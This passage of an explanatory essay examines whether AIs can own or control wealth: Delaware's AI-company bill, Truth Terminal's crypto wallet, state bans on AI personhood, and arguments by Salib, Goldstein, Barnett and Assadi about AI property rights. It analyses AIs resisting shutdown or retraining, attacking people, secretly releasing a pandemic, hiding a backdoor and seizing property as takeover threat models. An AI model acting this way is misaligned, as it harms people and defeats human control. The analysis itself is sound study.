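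A Delaware draft bill, *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, June 2026), would change this by creating a new kind of business, the artificial intelligence company. Its legally recognised manager could be an AI agent, and the state would supervise the first ones as a test. According to *Delaware AIC* (Stan, 2026), the company could own property, sign contracts and be sued. John Mark Zeberkiewicz, the bill's principal drafter, told Spotlight Delaware that such a company could do "anything that a company can do". He also said that the bill is meant to protect the company's owners from liability for what the AI does.

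The company would therefore have owners, and Cawley (2026), in *This US state wants to let AI set up and run*, notes that it would still need one human. So the AI would run the company without owning wealth itself. Hoel and Aguirre nevertheless object that this would in practice give the agent the rights of a corporation, and they see companies made up only of machines as a step towards disempowering people.

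Delaware matters because more than two thirds of Fortune 500 companies are registered there. According to Quinn, nobody had introduced the bill in the state legislature by 19 November, but it has already attracted attention in Washington. TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026) reports that James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, wrote to Delaware's governor in October asking for documents.

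Separate legal status could also make it harder for victims to get compensation. In a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026), Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank points out that AI entities cost almost nothing to create, so an owner can divide a business among many of them. A company with $10 million that causes $5 million of damage can pay in full. If its owner had split the business into 1,000 companies with $10,000 each, and one of them caused the damage, the victims might get only $10,000. If all 1,000 ran on the same faulty model, they could all cause damage at once.

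### Cryptocurrency and control without title

Land and shares usually have a registered owner, and a bank will want to know who its customer is. Cryptocurrency, by contrast, is recorded on a blockchain, a shared record of which address holds which coins. Each address has a private key, a long secret number that the holder uses to sign instructions to move coins. The network checks the signature but not who or what produced it, so an AI with the key can spend the coins as easily as a person can.

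An AI that holds the private key to a crypto wallet controls the coins in it but does not have legal title to them. A thief who copies an owner's key can also spend the coins, but they still legally belong to the owner, and a court can order the thief to return them. Similarly, if a company gives an AI agent a wallet to pay bills, the money in it belongs to the company.

A chatbot called Truth Terminal is the best-known case. Andy Ayrey, a researcher in New Zealand, set it up with an account on X in 2024, and the investor Marc Andreessen sent it $50,000 in bitcoin. That October, someone created a cryptocurrency called Goatseus Maximus, which the bot promoted. Strangers sent large amounts of it to a wallet associated with the bot, and as its price rose sharply, news reports called Truth Terminal the first AI millionaire.

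The bot legally owned nothing. Andreessen later described his payment as an unconditional research grant to Ayrey, which would make that money Ayrey's. It is less clear who owned the tokens sent by strangers, because a gift needs a recipient who can own it. A court would probably treat them as gifts to Ayrey, who controlled the wallet. It might instead decide that the gifts had failed and the tokens still belonged to the senders, most of whom are anonymous and unlikely to ask for them back. No court is known to have considered the question. Ayrey said he wanted a legal entity to hold the assets on the bot's behalf, but the entity would own them, and the people running it could decide how to spend them.

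Ayrey could access the money, but an AI could run on secure hardware that creates a wallet's key and never reveals it, even to the machine's owner. In October 2024, the AI company Nous Research and its collaborators tried this with a chatbot that temporarily had sole control of an X account and a crypto wallet. A court could still rule that the coins in such a wallet belonged to a person and order that person to switch off the machine. But if the machine held the only copy of the key, the coins would then be lost to everyone.

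If the person who set up such an AI disappeared, and the AI kept earning coins and paying for its own servers, the AI would not own the coins, but it might be hard to say who did. This is probably as close as an AI can now come to having money of its own. To invest the money in land or ordinary shares, it would still need a person or a company to hold the title.

### Laws that deny AIs personhood

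According to AI Frontiers, bills to prevent AIs from becoming legal persons have appeared in 12 American states since 2022. Four have become law, in Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee, and these laws differ a good deal.

Idaho's ban on AI personhood was the first. Under the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), which dates from 2022, AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho", and neither shall animals, inanimate objects or "environmental elements". The same section protects the status of companies and other entities that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. Linda Halsey, in an article Liebman mentions, argues that the ban conflicts with the personhood of corporations that AI operates. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because the legal person is the corporation, not the AI.

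The Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) goes further by barring the state's governmental entities, including its courts and legislature, from granting or recognising legal personhood for AI. The same rule covers ten other categories, including weather and astronomical objects. The Utah Code (2024) defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or of any other kind of person, so the ban rules out giving an AI the status of a company as well as that of a human being. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which campaigns for animal rights, has asked a state court to strike the law down, arguing in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025) that it is vague and unconstitutional. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026).

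North Dakota's and Tennessee's laws only define the word "person". Liebman notes that North Dakota's bill originally prohibited personhood for AI, and even for corporations, but the legislature replaced the prohibition with a general definition of "person". Tennessee's law, which the bill tracker FastDemocracy dates to 28 April 2026, excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines of any type from the definition of "person" in the state's code. Tennessee's legislature could still pass a law giving AIs a particular right.

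None of these four laws directly mentions AI ownership of property, but the Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* does. It would bar AI systems from "owning, controlling, or holding title to any form of property", including financial accounts and digital assets. Anything an AI generates or manages would belong to "the person responsible for the AI system's development, deployment, or operation". Under the bill, an AI also could not be appointed as a director, officer or manager of a company, or be held liable for harm.

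This would settle some of the questions about Truth Terminal, since Ayrey both developed and operated the bot. But the bill does not determine who gets the assets when one company develops an AI, another deploys it and a third operates it. Read literally, it would also give a customer's savings to the bank if the bank used an AI to manage them. A court would be unlikely to accept that, but the wording does not clearly distinguish property that an AI manages for somebody from property that would otherwise have no owner. A ban on controlling property would also do little to stop an AI from using a cryptocurrency key, which works whether or not the law recognises the control it gives.

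The Ohio bill is not law. It was still in a House committee in August 2026, according to the Ohio Senate's tracking page, *Declare A.I. systems nonsentient; prohibit legal personhood*, and it will lapse at the end of the year if the legislature does not pass it. Missouri and Wisconsin have considered bills with similar bans on AI owning property or holding company office, but neither state had enacted one by September. In Oklahoma, a bill against AI personhood passed the House by 94 votes to 2 and reached the Senate floor calendar in April, according to PolicyRisk's *Oklahoma HB 3546* (2026), but apparently went no further. In Kentucky, state representative Adrielle Camuel announced a bill in September that would deny AI legal personhood and stop people from using AI to avoid criminal liability, according to James's *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (2026).

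AI Frontiers expects the existing laws to have little immediate effect, because AIs had no rights to lose. Their main effect is to stop judges from recognising AIs as persons in future cases. They do not address companies that AIs run, so they would not clearly prevent Bayern's plan. Ohio's bill might prevent it, because the bill covers any "similar role" and the AI in an LLC without members does the work of a manager, though it holds no official post.

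### Europe's electronic persons

In a resolution of February 2017, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm caused by robots. One long-term option was to make the most sophisticated robots "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they caused. The aim was to compensate victims, but a robot that had to pay damages would have needed money or insurance, and so perhaps some property of its own.

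More than 150 experts in robotics, law and other fields signed an open letter against the idea in 2018, arguing that it rested on an overestimate of what robots could do and would let manufacturers escape responsibility. The Commission never proposed such a status, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that there was no need to give AI systems legal personality. The EU's AI Act of 2024 places its obligations on the people and companies that supply or use AI.

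### What the law permits, forbids and leaves unclear

The law generally permits an AI to manage a person's money. The person still owns the money and is bound by what the AI does with it, though financial regulators may require a licensed firm to be responsible for the service.

Present law also permits AI-run entities if humans own them and fill any offices the law reserves for people. Whether an AI can be the official manager depends on the type of company and the jurisdiction. Delaware might soon allow it, while a bill in Ohio would forbid it.

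An AI cannot own anything in its own right. Idaho and Utah forbid governments to make an AI an owner, and elsewhere AIs lack the legal capacity to own property. A legislature that wanted AI owners would have to create that capacity, as legislatures once did for companies.

The law is unclear when an AI controls wealth that no human can claim, such as a company without members or a wallet whose operator has disappeared. These cases matter most for the argument about outsaving, because that argument does not require an AI to hold title. If a court upheld Bayern's plan, AI-controlled wealth could start compounding outside human ownership even in a state that had banned AI personhood.

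## What would people gain or lose by letting AIs own property?

AIs will be able to own property only if lawmakers let them, so it matters whether people would benefit. Salib and Goldstein argue that people would, because being able to trade would make AIs less likely to attack them, and letting AIs keep their earnings would make the economy grow faster. Both arguments could hold even if people's share of the world's wealth fell.

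### Why AIs and people might fight

Their safety argument, published in the Virginia Law Review in 2026, concerns AIs of roughly human ability whose goals differ somewhat from people's. Such an AI might win or lose a conflict with people. Under current law, the company that developed it owns it. If the AI's goals overlapped with the company's by 40%, and a new model's would overlap by 80%, the company would want to replace it. The AI would have a reason to resist, because it could not pursue its goals after being shut down. The police and the government would take the company's side.

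Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which people and AIs each choose once between attacking and ignoring the other. For people, an attack could mean shutting the AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. The payoffs are only illustrative.

| | AIs attack | AIs ignore people |
|---|---|---|
| People attack | 1,000 each | People 5,000, AIs 0 |
| People ignore AIs | People 0, AIs 5,000 | 3,000 each |

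People do better by attacking, whether or not the AIs attack. They get 1,000 instead of 0 if the AIs attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the AIs don't. The same is true for the AIs, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. Both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although peace would have given them 3,000 each.

The prisoner's dilemma arises only if a surprise attack is worth more than peace. If an unanswered attack were worth only 2,500, each side would prefer peace as long as it expected the other to keep it. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible, and chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

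Threats of punishment would not help, because AIs already expect people to shut them down. A right not to be deleted might help, but only for some payoffs. People would have to give up more than 1,000 of their payoff to make obedience more attractive to AIs than rebellion, and keep more than 3,000 to prefer this arrangement to leaving the AIs alone. They can do both if an unanswered attack gives the attacker 5,000, but not if it gives 3,999. AIs might also doubt that people would keep respecting a right that required them to give up so much.

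### How trade could keep the peace

People and AIs could not rely on a contract not to fight, because no court would be left to enforce it if the AIs overthrew humanity. But courts could enforce ordinary contracts, such as one in which an AI designs a vaccine in exchange for computing time. The AI would also need property rights, so that its owner could not confiscate the payment, and the right to sue anyone who damaged it, so that people could not get its work by threatening to damage it.

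In the model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. A successful attack is worth 5,000, but any attack ends all future trade. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it would have gained from a successful attack.

Salib and Goldstein leave out discounting and say that including it would generally only increase the number of exchanges needed. That is true only if both sides are patient enough. If each exchange counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would be worth more. Roughly speaking, an AI would stay peaceful only if a year of trade were worth more than its discount rate times the value of a successful attack, which comes to about 50 at a discount rate of 1% and about 250 at 5%. The patience that helps an AI outsave people would therefore also make it less likely to attack them, as long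 as it expected the trade to last.

War remains possible even when trade is worth more, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. A side that thought the other equally likely to attack or to trade would choose trade only if it expected to gain at least 6,000 from it, which would take 2,000 exchanges. This risk of war is one reason Salib and Goldstein favour granting the rights early, while people could still easily force AIs to work for nothing. Giving up that advantage would show AIs that people meant to cooperate.

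There is evidence that trade reduces conflict among people. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. It is unclear how far this applies to AIs, which would not share people's fear of injury or need for neighbours.

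Barnett (2024), in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, similarly argues that an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible has less reason to steal them if it can openly buy or manufacture them. In the discussion that followed, the researcher Steven Byrnes objected that an AI with property would still want more than the law allowed. He said it might secretly release a pandemic if this would double its wealth and the chance of getting caught was 40%.

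Whether an AI would take that gamble depends on its attitude to risk. If getting caught meant losing everything, an AI that cared only about its average wealth would accept, because a 60% chance of doubling its money is worth 20% more on average than keeping what it has. An AI that followed the Kelly rule would refuse any gamble that could ruin it. Barnett replied that most AIs would do better by obeying well-designed laws, but Byrnes pointed out that a single AI that disobeyed them would be enough to cause a pandemic.

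### If people had nothing to sell

Trade can keep the peace only while people have something to offer. Because of what economists call comparative advantage, they might still have something to offer even if AIs were better at every job. Salib and Goldstein give the example of a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could prepare her tax return in half an hour. That would cost her $500 in lost earnings, so she does better to pay an accountant $300, even though the accountant takes twice as long.

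An AI that was short of chips but had plenty of electricity might pay people to look after its servers, because people don't need chips to work. If it were short of energy instead, it would do the work itself, because people need energy too. Salib and Goldstein concede that, in that case, the AI would be better off seizing the world's power supply and letting people starve.

Forethought argues that comparative advantage could keep pay rising after full automation, but accepts that pay could also fall to zero. Barnett's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* considers a future in which people could not live on their pay. They could still lease land or lend capital to AIs, but this would give AIs less reason to keep the peace than employing people would. An AI would lose its workers' labour if it killed them, but it could seize its landlord's land and stop paying rent.

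### When property would make AIs more dangerous

Salib and Goldstein concede that rights would increase the danger if three conditions held together:

1. The AI that receives them is strong enough to threaten people but not yet strong enough to win easily.
2. It can use its rights to become much more powerful.
3. It eventually becomes so powerful that war would cost it little and trade with people would bring it nothing.

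In that case, rights would delay the war until people could not win it. Outsaving makes the second condition easier to meet, because an AI that reinvested nearly all its income would keep gaining resources without breaking any law.

To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve their own abilities without human oversight, and the law could forbid them to invest in weapons or political influence. They would have no right to copy themselves freely and no general right to privacy. People could also build a system to cripple advanced chip production in an emergency, which would hurt AIs much more than people.

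These duties restrict what an AI may buy, but not how much it may own. An AI could obey them for decades by holding index funds, then spend the resulting fortune on weapons all at once. Salib and Goldstein reply that withholding rights would make conflict practically certain, so granting rights could at worst postpone it. Their argument holds only if their prisoner's dilemma describes the real situation. If people could control AIs without granting them rights, then granting rights would mean giving up that control for little gain in safety.

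### Would free AIs make the economy grow faster?

The growth argument appears in *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, which Windfall Trust published as a short version of a longer academic article. It compares AIs that cannot keep their earnings with serfs and slaves, and says that unfree labour holds back an economy in four ways. Unfree workers make less effort because somebody else gets what they produce. They have little reason to invent anything. Their owners may keep them from the work where they would be most useful, as OpenAI would if it refused to let its best models do research for Anthropic. And the law cannot hold them to a contract or make them pay for damage, because they have nothing to lose.

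Historical evidence suggests that economic freedom can raise output substantially. According to Markevich and Zhuravskaya, the end of serfdom in Russia raised industrial output by 39–86% and total output by nearly 18%. Kornai found that energy workers in East Germany were less than half as productive as those in West Germany. After the Soviet Union collectivised its farms, the roughly 3% of sown land that stayed private produced 40–60% of the country's food. This last comparison exaggerates the benefit of freedom, because private plots specialised in products like vegetables and livestock, which yield a lot from little land.

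It is uncertain how much of this would apply to AIs. Developers can train an AI to work hard, which no landlord could do to a serf. They can also rent it to whoever pays most, except perhaps a rival company, so prices can still guide it to useful work. The essay replies that AIs are harder to monitor and punish than people, and that owners lack the information to put each AI where it is most useful.

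The gain from freeing Russia's serfs also included whatever the former serfs kept for themselves, which counted towards human welfare because they were people. Wealth that AIs kept would not make people any richer.

A one-time jump in output also doesn't justify giving away a large share of it. If AI rights raised output by 18% and AIs took half, people would have 59% of what they would otherwise have had. They would gain only if AIs took less than about 15%. The essay's argument therefore depends on a lasting increase in growth, mainly from AIs inventing more.

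### How long would people take to break even?

In the essay's example, AIs end up with half of all resources, but the economy grows faster than it would have with unfree AIs. Eventually it is more than twice as large as it would have been, and half of it is more than people would otherwise have had. The essay does not say how much faster the growth would be. If it were two percentage points a year, people's income would catch up after

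ln 2 / 0.02 ≈ 35 years.

With one extra point of growth it would take 69 years, and with five, 14. People would also have lost income in the meantime. If the economy would otherwise have grown by 3% a year, they would make up that loss about 52 years from the start with two extra points.

All this assumes that the AIs' share stays at half, but it would grow if they saved more than people. Suppose that without AI rights people own all capital, earn 5% on it and save 70% of their income. Their wealth then grows by 3.5% a year. Now suppose that AIs receive half of the capital and save 99% of their income, while the return stays at 5%. After 76 years the economy is twice as large as it would have been, which is the point at which, according to the essay, the benefits outweigh the cost. But by then people own only a quarter of it, so they are still half as rich as they would have been without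 AI rights. They never catch up, because all of the extra growth comes from the AIs' saving and belongs to the AIs.

Human wealth grows at s_H·r, so people who keep saving the same fraction of their income can recover the initial loss only if AI rights raise the return they earn. The table shows how long recovering the loss takes when the return without AI rights is 5%.

| Return with AI rights | Growth of human wealth | Years until human income catches up | Years until human wealth catches up | Human share of wealth at that point |
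|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5% | Never | Never | – |
| 6% | 4.2% | 73 | 99 | 15% |
| 8% | 5.6% | 11 | 33 | 32% |
| 10% | 7.0% | 0 | 20 | 36% |

Income catches up before wealth because people also earn more on the wealth they have left. A rise in the return from 5% to 8% would leave most people under 50 better off, even though AIs would own two thirds of everything by the time human wealth had caught up. A rise to 6% would mostly benefit people not yet born.

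### Would paying AIs lower the return?

AIs would more likely earn their wealth as wages than receive half of all capital at once, and those wages would come out of the profits of the firms that hired them. The data centre in the earlier example had revenue of $400 million and made a profit of $80 million, a 10% return on its owners' $800 million. If it paid its AI 5% of revenue, profit would fall to $60 million and the return to 7.5%. The AI would have to raise revenue by about 5%, without adding other costs, to make up for its pay. If freedom raised the AI's output by 18%, as it raised output in Russia, revenue would rise to $472 million. The owners would then gain as long as the AI was paid less than $72 million.

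Competition among copies of an AI could push their pay down to the cost of running them. Lukas Finnveden raised this objection in a discussion of Barnett's *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (2025), and added that people would start out with all the wealth. Barnett answered that AIs might earn more than their running costs until they became plentiful, and that regulation could keep them scarce for longer. He suggested that if GPT-4o could have sold its own services for $20 a month, it could have covered its hosting costs and perhaps had money left over.

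If Finnveden is right, AIs would not dilute human wealth, but they would gain nothing from working harder and have little to lose by breaking the law. Both of Salib and Goldstein's arguments are strongest if AIs earn much more than their upkeep, which would also let them outsave people.

AIs that kept their earnings would also be less profitable to build, so the essay suggests giving developers a share of what their AIs earn. A share of wages alone would only slow the AIs' accumulation of wealth, because their investment income would keep compounding. At the saving rates used above, 30% of all their income, including investment income, would be enough to stop the AIs' share of wealth from rising. The payments would make people richer, but most of the money would go to the shareholders of AI companies.

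The essay's answer to inequality between people and AIs is to tax and redistribute large fortunes, whoever holds them. A 30% tax on AIs' income would have the same effect on their share of wealth as the payments to developers, and the government could spread the money more widely. Many countries already tax company profits at about that rate. But the tax would have to be much higher if AIs were very patient and returns were low. In the earlier example with discount rates of 1% and 5%, the required rate was 80% at a 5% return. Salib and Goldstein warn in their safety article that very heavy taxes would make AIs' property and contract rights almost worthless. Such a tax could protect people's share of wealth but remove the AIs' reason to cooperate.

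### Does a smaller share matter?

Barnett thinks people could accept a much smaller share of wealth and power if the change were peaceful, meaning that AIs didn't steal their wealth, take away all their legal rights or make the planet uninhabitable. He borrows Beren's comparison with the landowning aristocracy but draws a more optimistic conclusion, because many aristocrats invested in industry and became richer.

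His main argument is moral. People let children grow up, gain adult freedoms and become powerful, and he sees no reason to treat an equally sophisticated mind differently because it runs on a computer. He also asks readers to imagine parents who genetically engineer a child to serve them and brainwash it if it develops wishes of its own. Most people would be horrified, he says, but many researchers talk about AI in a similar way. If he is right, an AI's gain can make up for a human's loss, and the break-even calculation leaves out half the benefit.

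This depends on whether AIs have interests that matter. Barnett leans towards the view that having meaningful preferences is enough. Guillaume Corlouer replied that AIs might be highly capable without being conscious, in which case giving them moral weight could be a mistake. Another reader noted that AIs' preferences depend on how people train them. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet had legal rights, the reader wrote, Anthropic could simply ask it to sign them all back. In his 2024 essay, Barnett treated this kind of loyalty as an advantage. He argued that AIs that shared people's goals could give their income to people, so people would lose little by letting them own property.

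Harlan takes the opposite view in *It's game over for people if AI gains legal personhood* (2025), an opinion piece in The Hill. Harlan warns that AIs could quietly acquire rights to own property, sign contracts and hold financial assets until they are an economic force that people "cannot easily challenge". The piece cites Uber drivers, who take instructions from software and are easy to replace, as an early sign of what this could be like.

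Barnett and Harlan could both be right about the economics, because people might become much richer and still be unable to outbid or outvote AIs. Harlan's warning is stronger where AIs and people compete for something scarce, such as land or political influence. The outcome also depends on whether AIs would respect the property of people who had become too poor to resist them. Assadi expects they would, because they would want their own property to be secure.

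### Who gets the income if AIs own nothing?

Many people would rather not take the risk of giving AIs rights. The Future of Life Institute's *Should AIs be people too?* cites a June 2026 poll in which 77% of registered voters said AI should always remain a tool under human control. Only 11% thought advanced AIs should eventually be eligible for rights or personhood. The institute's chairman, Max Tegmark, has said that granting robots rights would be "the dumbest thing we have ever done in human history".

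An effective ban on AIs owning property would keep all income in human hands, but it would not determine which people received it. AIs' earnings would go first to the companies that own them. Competition might lead those companies to pass some of the money on to customers through lower prices. The rest would go to shareholders, so people who own no shares would receive none of those profits.

*Life after work*, from Mechanize, an AI company that Barnett co-founded, is more hopeful. It compares future humans to the citizens of Qatar, where migrants make up 94% of the workforce but only citizens qualify for most welfare benefits, including pensions of at least $5,700 a month. Qataris get these benefits from their government because they are citizens, but owning AIs through private companies would not give everyone a similar claim.

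People who lived on public payments could do better if AIs owned property. Suppose the government taxes all capital income at 20% and divides the money equally among people, who spend it. As before, AIs own either nothing or half of all capital, the return is 5%, and people save 70% of their after-tax income while AIs save 99%. The payments start out the same in both cases because the government taxes the same total income. But the AIs' saving makes that total grow faster, and after about 95 years the payments are twice as large as under a ban on AI ownership. A person who lived entirely on shares would always be half as rich as under the ban.

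## Would people keep what they own as their share shrinks?

The calculations so far mostly assume that people keep their property and earn the market return on it. If either assumption fails, the human share of wealth can fall even if AIs save no more than people do. People might earn lower returns than AIs, which would reduce their share just as low saving does. Or somebody might take their property, by force or by changing the law, which would reduce their wealth as well as their share.

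### Owning the wrong kind of capital

Beren's comparison between people and the landed aristocracy is mainly about returns. Before the Industrial Revolution, capital mostly meant farmland. Landlords knew roughly what each field would yield, and one tenant farmed about as well as another, so they could charge nearly the whole surplus as rent. Factories produced far more per acre, and only the industrialist knew what a site was worth to the business. An industrialist who started with a small loan and one factory could keep reinvesting the profits and end up richer than the landlord. Within a century or two, landowners had lost their economic dominance, even in countries where nobody confiscated their land.

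Beren also expects AI to create new kinds of capital, and AIs to recognise the valuable ones first. Many households already own the wrong kind of capital. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, and Trammell and Patel think a cheap house will gain almost nothing from automation. Such a house does not help to make chips, robots or energy, and little of its value comes from the land, since the price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Shares should do better, but 42% of Americans own none, and the richest tenth of households own 93% of publicly traded shares. A family can sell its house and buy shares, but if another person buys the house, people as a whole still own it.

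The more new capital goes to newcomers, the faster the human share would be diluted. Suppose total wealth grows at a rate g, everyone saves the same fraction of income, and AIs that start new companies capture a fraction φ of the growth. Existing owners' wealth then grows at (1 − φ)g, and the human share halves every ln 2/(φg) years.

| Growth captured by AI newcomers | 5% growth | 10% growth | 30% growth |
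|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,386 years | 693 years | 231 years |
| 20% | 69 years | 35 years | 12 years |
| 50% | 28 years | 14 years | 5 years |

Beren's illustrative 1% leak would therefore take centuries to matter unless growth were extremely fast. But he thinks existing owners probably capture less than half of the value that growth creates. If owners captured half and AIs got the rest, the human share would halve every 14 years at 10% growth, although human wealth would still grow by 5% a year. This probably overstates the danger, because much of the value that owners don't capture today goes to workers and customers, who spend most of it.

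The AIs would also have to own the companies they founded, instead of running them for people.

### Could people buy the whole market?

An index fund that held every asset would protect people from owning the wrong ones. Beren objects that real index funds mostly hold established companies, while much of the growth happens in start-ups that few outsiders can invest in. In *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*, his June conversation with the two economists, Patel made a similar point about the Rockefellers. Their heirs might be trillionaires if the family fortune had grown as fast as the economy, but index funds did not exist a century ago, and a small fraction of the companies of that time produced most of the later gains. He suspected that ordinary investors could track the economy only for a short period, which ended about five years ago as more of the gains moved to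 private companies.

Trammell was less worried. He estimated that private companies made up well under 20% of the market value of American companies, excluding tiny ones, and he expected OpenAI and Anthropic to go public soon. Events have partly supported him. In their December 2025 essay, Trammell and Patel named xAI as a company that the sultan of Oman could invest in but an ordinary pension saver could not. xAI has since become part of SpaceX, which went public in 2026, and MSCI's *Investment Trends in Focus* (2026) called that listing "a real-world test of index methodology".

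Even a small private sector can add a lot to the market's overall return if it grows fast. Suppose private companies make up a fifth of the market and gain 20% a year, while public ones gain 7%. A fund that leaves out the private companies then earns 2.6 percentage points less than the overall market. When a private company lists, the fund can buy it only at a price that already includes the growth investors expect.

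Small investors who want to invest earlier may pay high fees. According to notes from Princeton's finance centre, Goldman Sachs charged clients a management fee of 1.25% a year plus 17.5% of any gains for access to a round of investment in Anthropic. Morgan Stanley offered the same round for a one-time fee of 1%. If a $100,000 investment tripled in five years, Goldman's clients would pay about $41,000 in fees and Morgan Stanley's would pay $1,000.

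Private markets would matter less if most of the gains from AI went to the companies and people who use it. Imas pointed out that this happened with electricity, whereas social media platforms kept most of the gains. If freely available AI models stay only six to nine months behind the best ones, every large company can use them, and an ordinary index fund will capture much of the benefit.

People could also lose good investments by making bad trades. AI researcher Jan Kulveit's *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (2026) compares people dealing with far more capable AIs to five-year-olds dealing with adults. Children know less than adults and are easily talked into wanting something else. Laws protect children from some of this, and Kulveit thinks adults may need similar protection. Such laws might stop people from selling their shares too cheaply, but they would also restrict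 what people could do with their own property.

### Why AIs might leave human property alone

Salib and Goldstein expect trade with people to keep AIs peaceful. Assadi argues that human property could be safe even if people had nothing to sell except the use of what they owned. He treats secure property as a focal point, meaning an arrangement that everyone follows because they expect everyone else to. His argument runs roughly as follows:

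1. Secure property lets owners plan around one another and gives them a reason to work and invest.
2. If some AIs took everything people owned, other owners would fear being next.
3. Those owners would work and invest less, so there would be less to buy.
4. AIs with property would lose from this even if nobody touched their own.
5. They therefore have a reason to leave human property alone, and perhaps to stop other AIs from taking it.

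Assadi's example is Alaska, whose private and state-owned wealth is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could change the constitution, strip Alaskans of their rights and divide the money. He thinks the main reason they don't is that nobody's property would feel safe afterwards.

But Alaskans work, and they are much like other Americans. In the AXRP interview, the host, Daniel Filan, suggested that AIs could treat owners who produce something differently from owners who don't, so working AIs would have little to fear. Assadi replied that AIs become obsolete too. An old model that could no longer compete would live on its savings, as people would, so a rule against idle owners would threaten every AI that expected to be overtaken. The most advanced AIs might not worry about themselves, but they might need the work of weaker AIs, which could go on strike.

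Filan answered that the strongest AIs could get rid of the weaker ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. Assadi thought the weaker AIs might destroy the computers first. He also expected small models to remain the cheapest way to do simple work, so the strongest AIs would have to replace the ones they got rid of.

The fear of being next would not need to be large. Suppose people own a fraction h of all wealth. If AIs took it and shared it out in proportion to what they already had, each AI's income would be multiplied by 1/(1 − h). But suppose each AI then faced an extra chance q every year of losing everything. An AI with discount rate ρ would value the same income at only ρ/(ρ + q) of what it was worth before. If the AI cares only about its expected income, taking human property pays only if

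q < ρ × h/(1 − h)

The table shows how high the extra yearly risk would have to be to deter AIs.

| Human share of wealth | AIs' gain from taking it | AIs with a 1% discount rate | AIs with a 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1% | 5% |
| 10% | 11% | 0.11% | 0.56% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.01% | 0.05% |

By this measure, dilution would make people safer, because there would be less to take from them. As with trade, patient AIs would be easier to deter. Counting the losses from a fight or a fall in output would strengthen the case for leaving people alone. But if AIs were sure that the taking would stop with people, q would be zero and any gain would make taking worthwhile.

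### Three ways the argument could fail

Assadi considers three rules that AIs might adopt instead of respecting everyone's property. The first is that a single superintelligent AI owns everything. Such an AI would have no other owners to frighten, so the argument holds only if AI develops gradually enough for many AIs to share power. Around the start of 2026, Assadi put the chance of runaway improvement in AI software at 5 to 10%, partly because computing power and data would run short.

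Under the second rule, only AIs that are superhumanly good at coordinating would own property. Assadi doubts that even very rational AIs could act as one, because they might hide information from each other or be unable to guarantee they would keep their promises. Sharing their code would not fully solve this, since neural networks are hard to interpret. They could jointly build another AI to enforce a treaty, but one of them might hide a back door in it. Kulveit notes that even before any bargaining, it is unclear how to count AIs, because they can copy and merge themselves. A million copies of one model might have separate bank accounts but still behave like a single owner.

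The third rule is that AIs own property and people don't. Assadi sees no particular reason for AIs to divide the world this way, and thinks that denying them rights would make the division more likely. He notes that Amazon is vastly more sophisticated than a man selling ice cream on the beach, yet doesn't take the man's property. But the police and the courts protect the ice cream seller, so the comparison is weak evidence of what would happen if Amazon controlled them.

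Having more AIs also raises the chance that at least one tries to take human property. Filan imagined that each AI might have a 0.5% chance of trying, which would make the chance of at least one attempt 39% with 100 independent AIs. He also imagined that one attempt could make others more likely. Assadi accepted that such a chain reaction was possible, but thought AIs might police each other. He put the risk of something like human extinction or enslavement at roughly 5 to 10% if AIs had property rights, and perhaps twice that if they didn't.

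### What happened when owners lost their property

Assadi's main evidence that confiscation ruins economies is War Communism, the Bolsheviks' attempt to abolish most private property between 1918 and 1921. He told AXRP that industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. A civil war caused some of this decline. The Bolsheviks also took peasants' grain, which gave the peasants a direct reason to plant less.

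People living off their investments would be more like landlords, and taking property from owners who do not work need not cause an economic collapse. After the Second World War, Japan's government made landlords sell most of their rented farmland for payments that inflation soon made almost worthless, and the economy then grew rapidly for two decades.

Assadi also argues that conquerors have rarely taken everything. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and the rulers of Hyderabad kept their lands throughout British rule. After the Mongols conquered China, they reportedly planned to kill the population and turn the country into pasture, until their adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the people instead. But the Mongols spared people who could work and pay taxes, and the Spanish needed local rulers to help them govern. After full automation, people would offer neither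 advantage. And by Assadi's own account, Hyderabad's rulers lost their lands in 1948, after a new state had replaced the one that protected their property.

The Cherokee are a harder case for Assadi. They took up modern farming and a government similar to the American one, as Thomas Jefferson's policy encouraged, and made treaties with the United States. Andrew Jackson's administration expelled them anyway. Assadi calls the expulsion irrational, because it gave other tribes less reason to trust American promises and made the wars with them more costly. However, white Americans did not conclude that their own farms would be next. Jefferson's plan, which Assadi considers economically rational though perhaps not just, would have left the tribes with perhaps a tenth of their land.

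Assadi accepts Tasmania as the most plausible case of one group gaining by taking everything from another. The British had far more advanced technology than the Tasmanians, and the two had never shared a legal system. AIs may one day be that far ahead of people, but he expects that by then both will have lived under the same property law for a long time.

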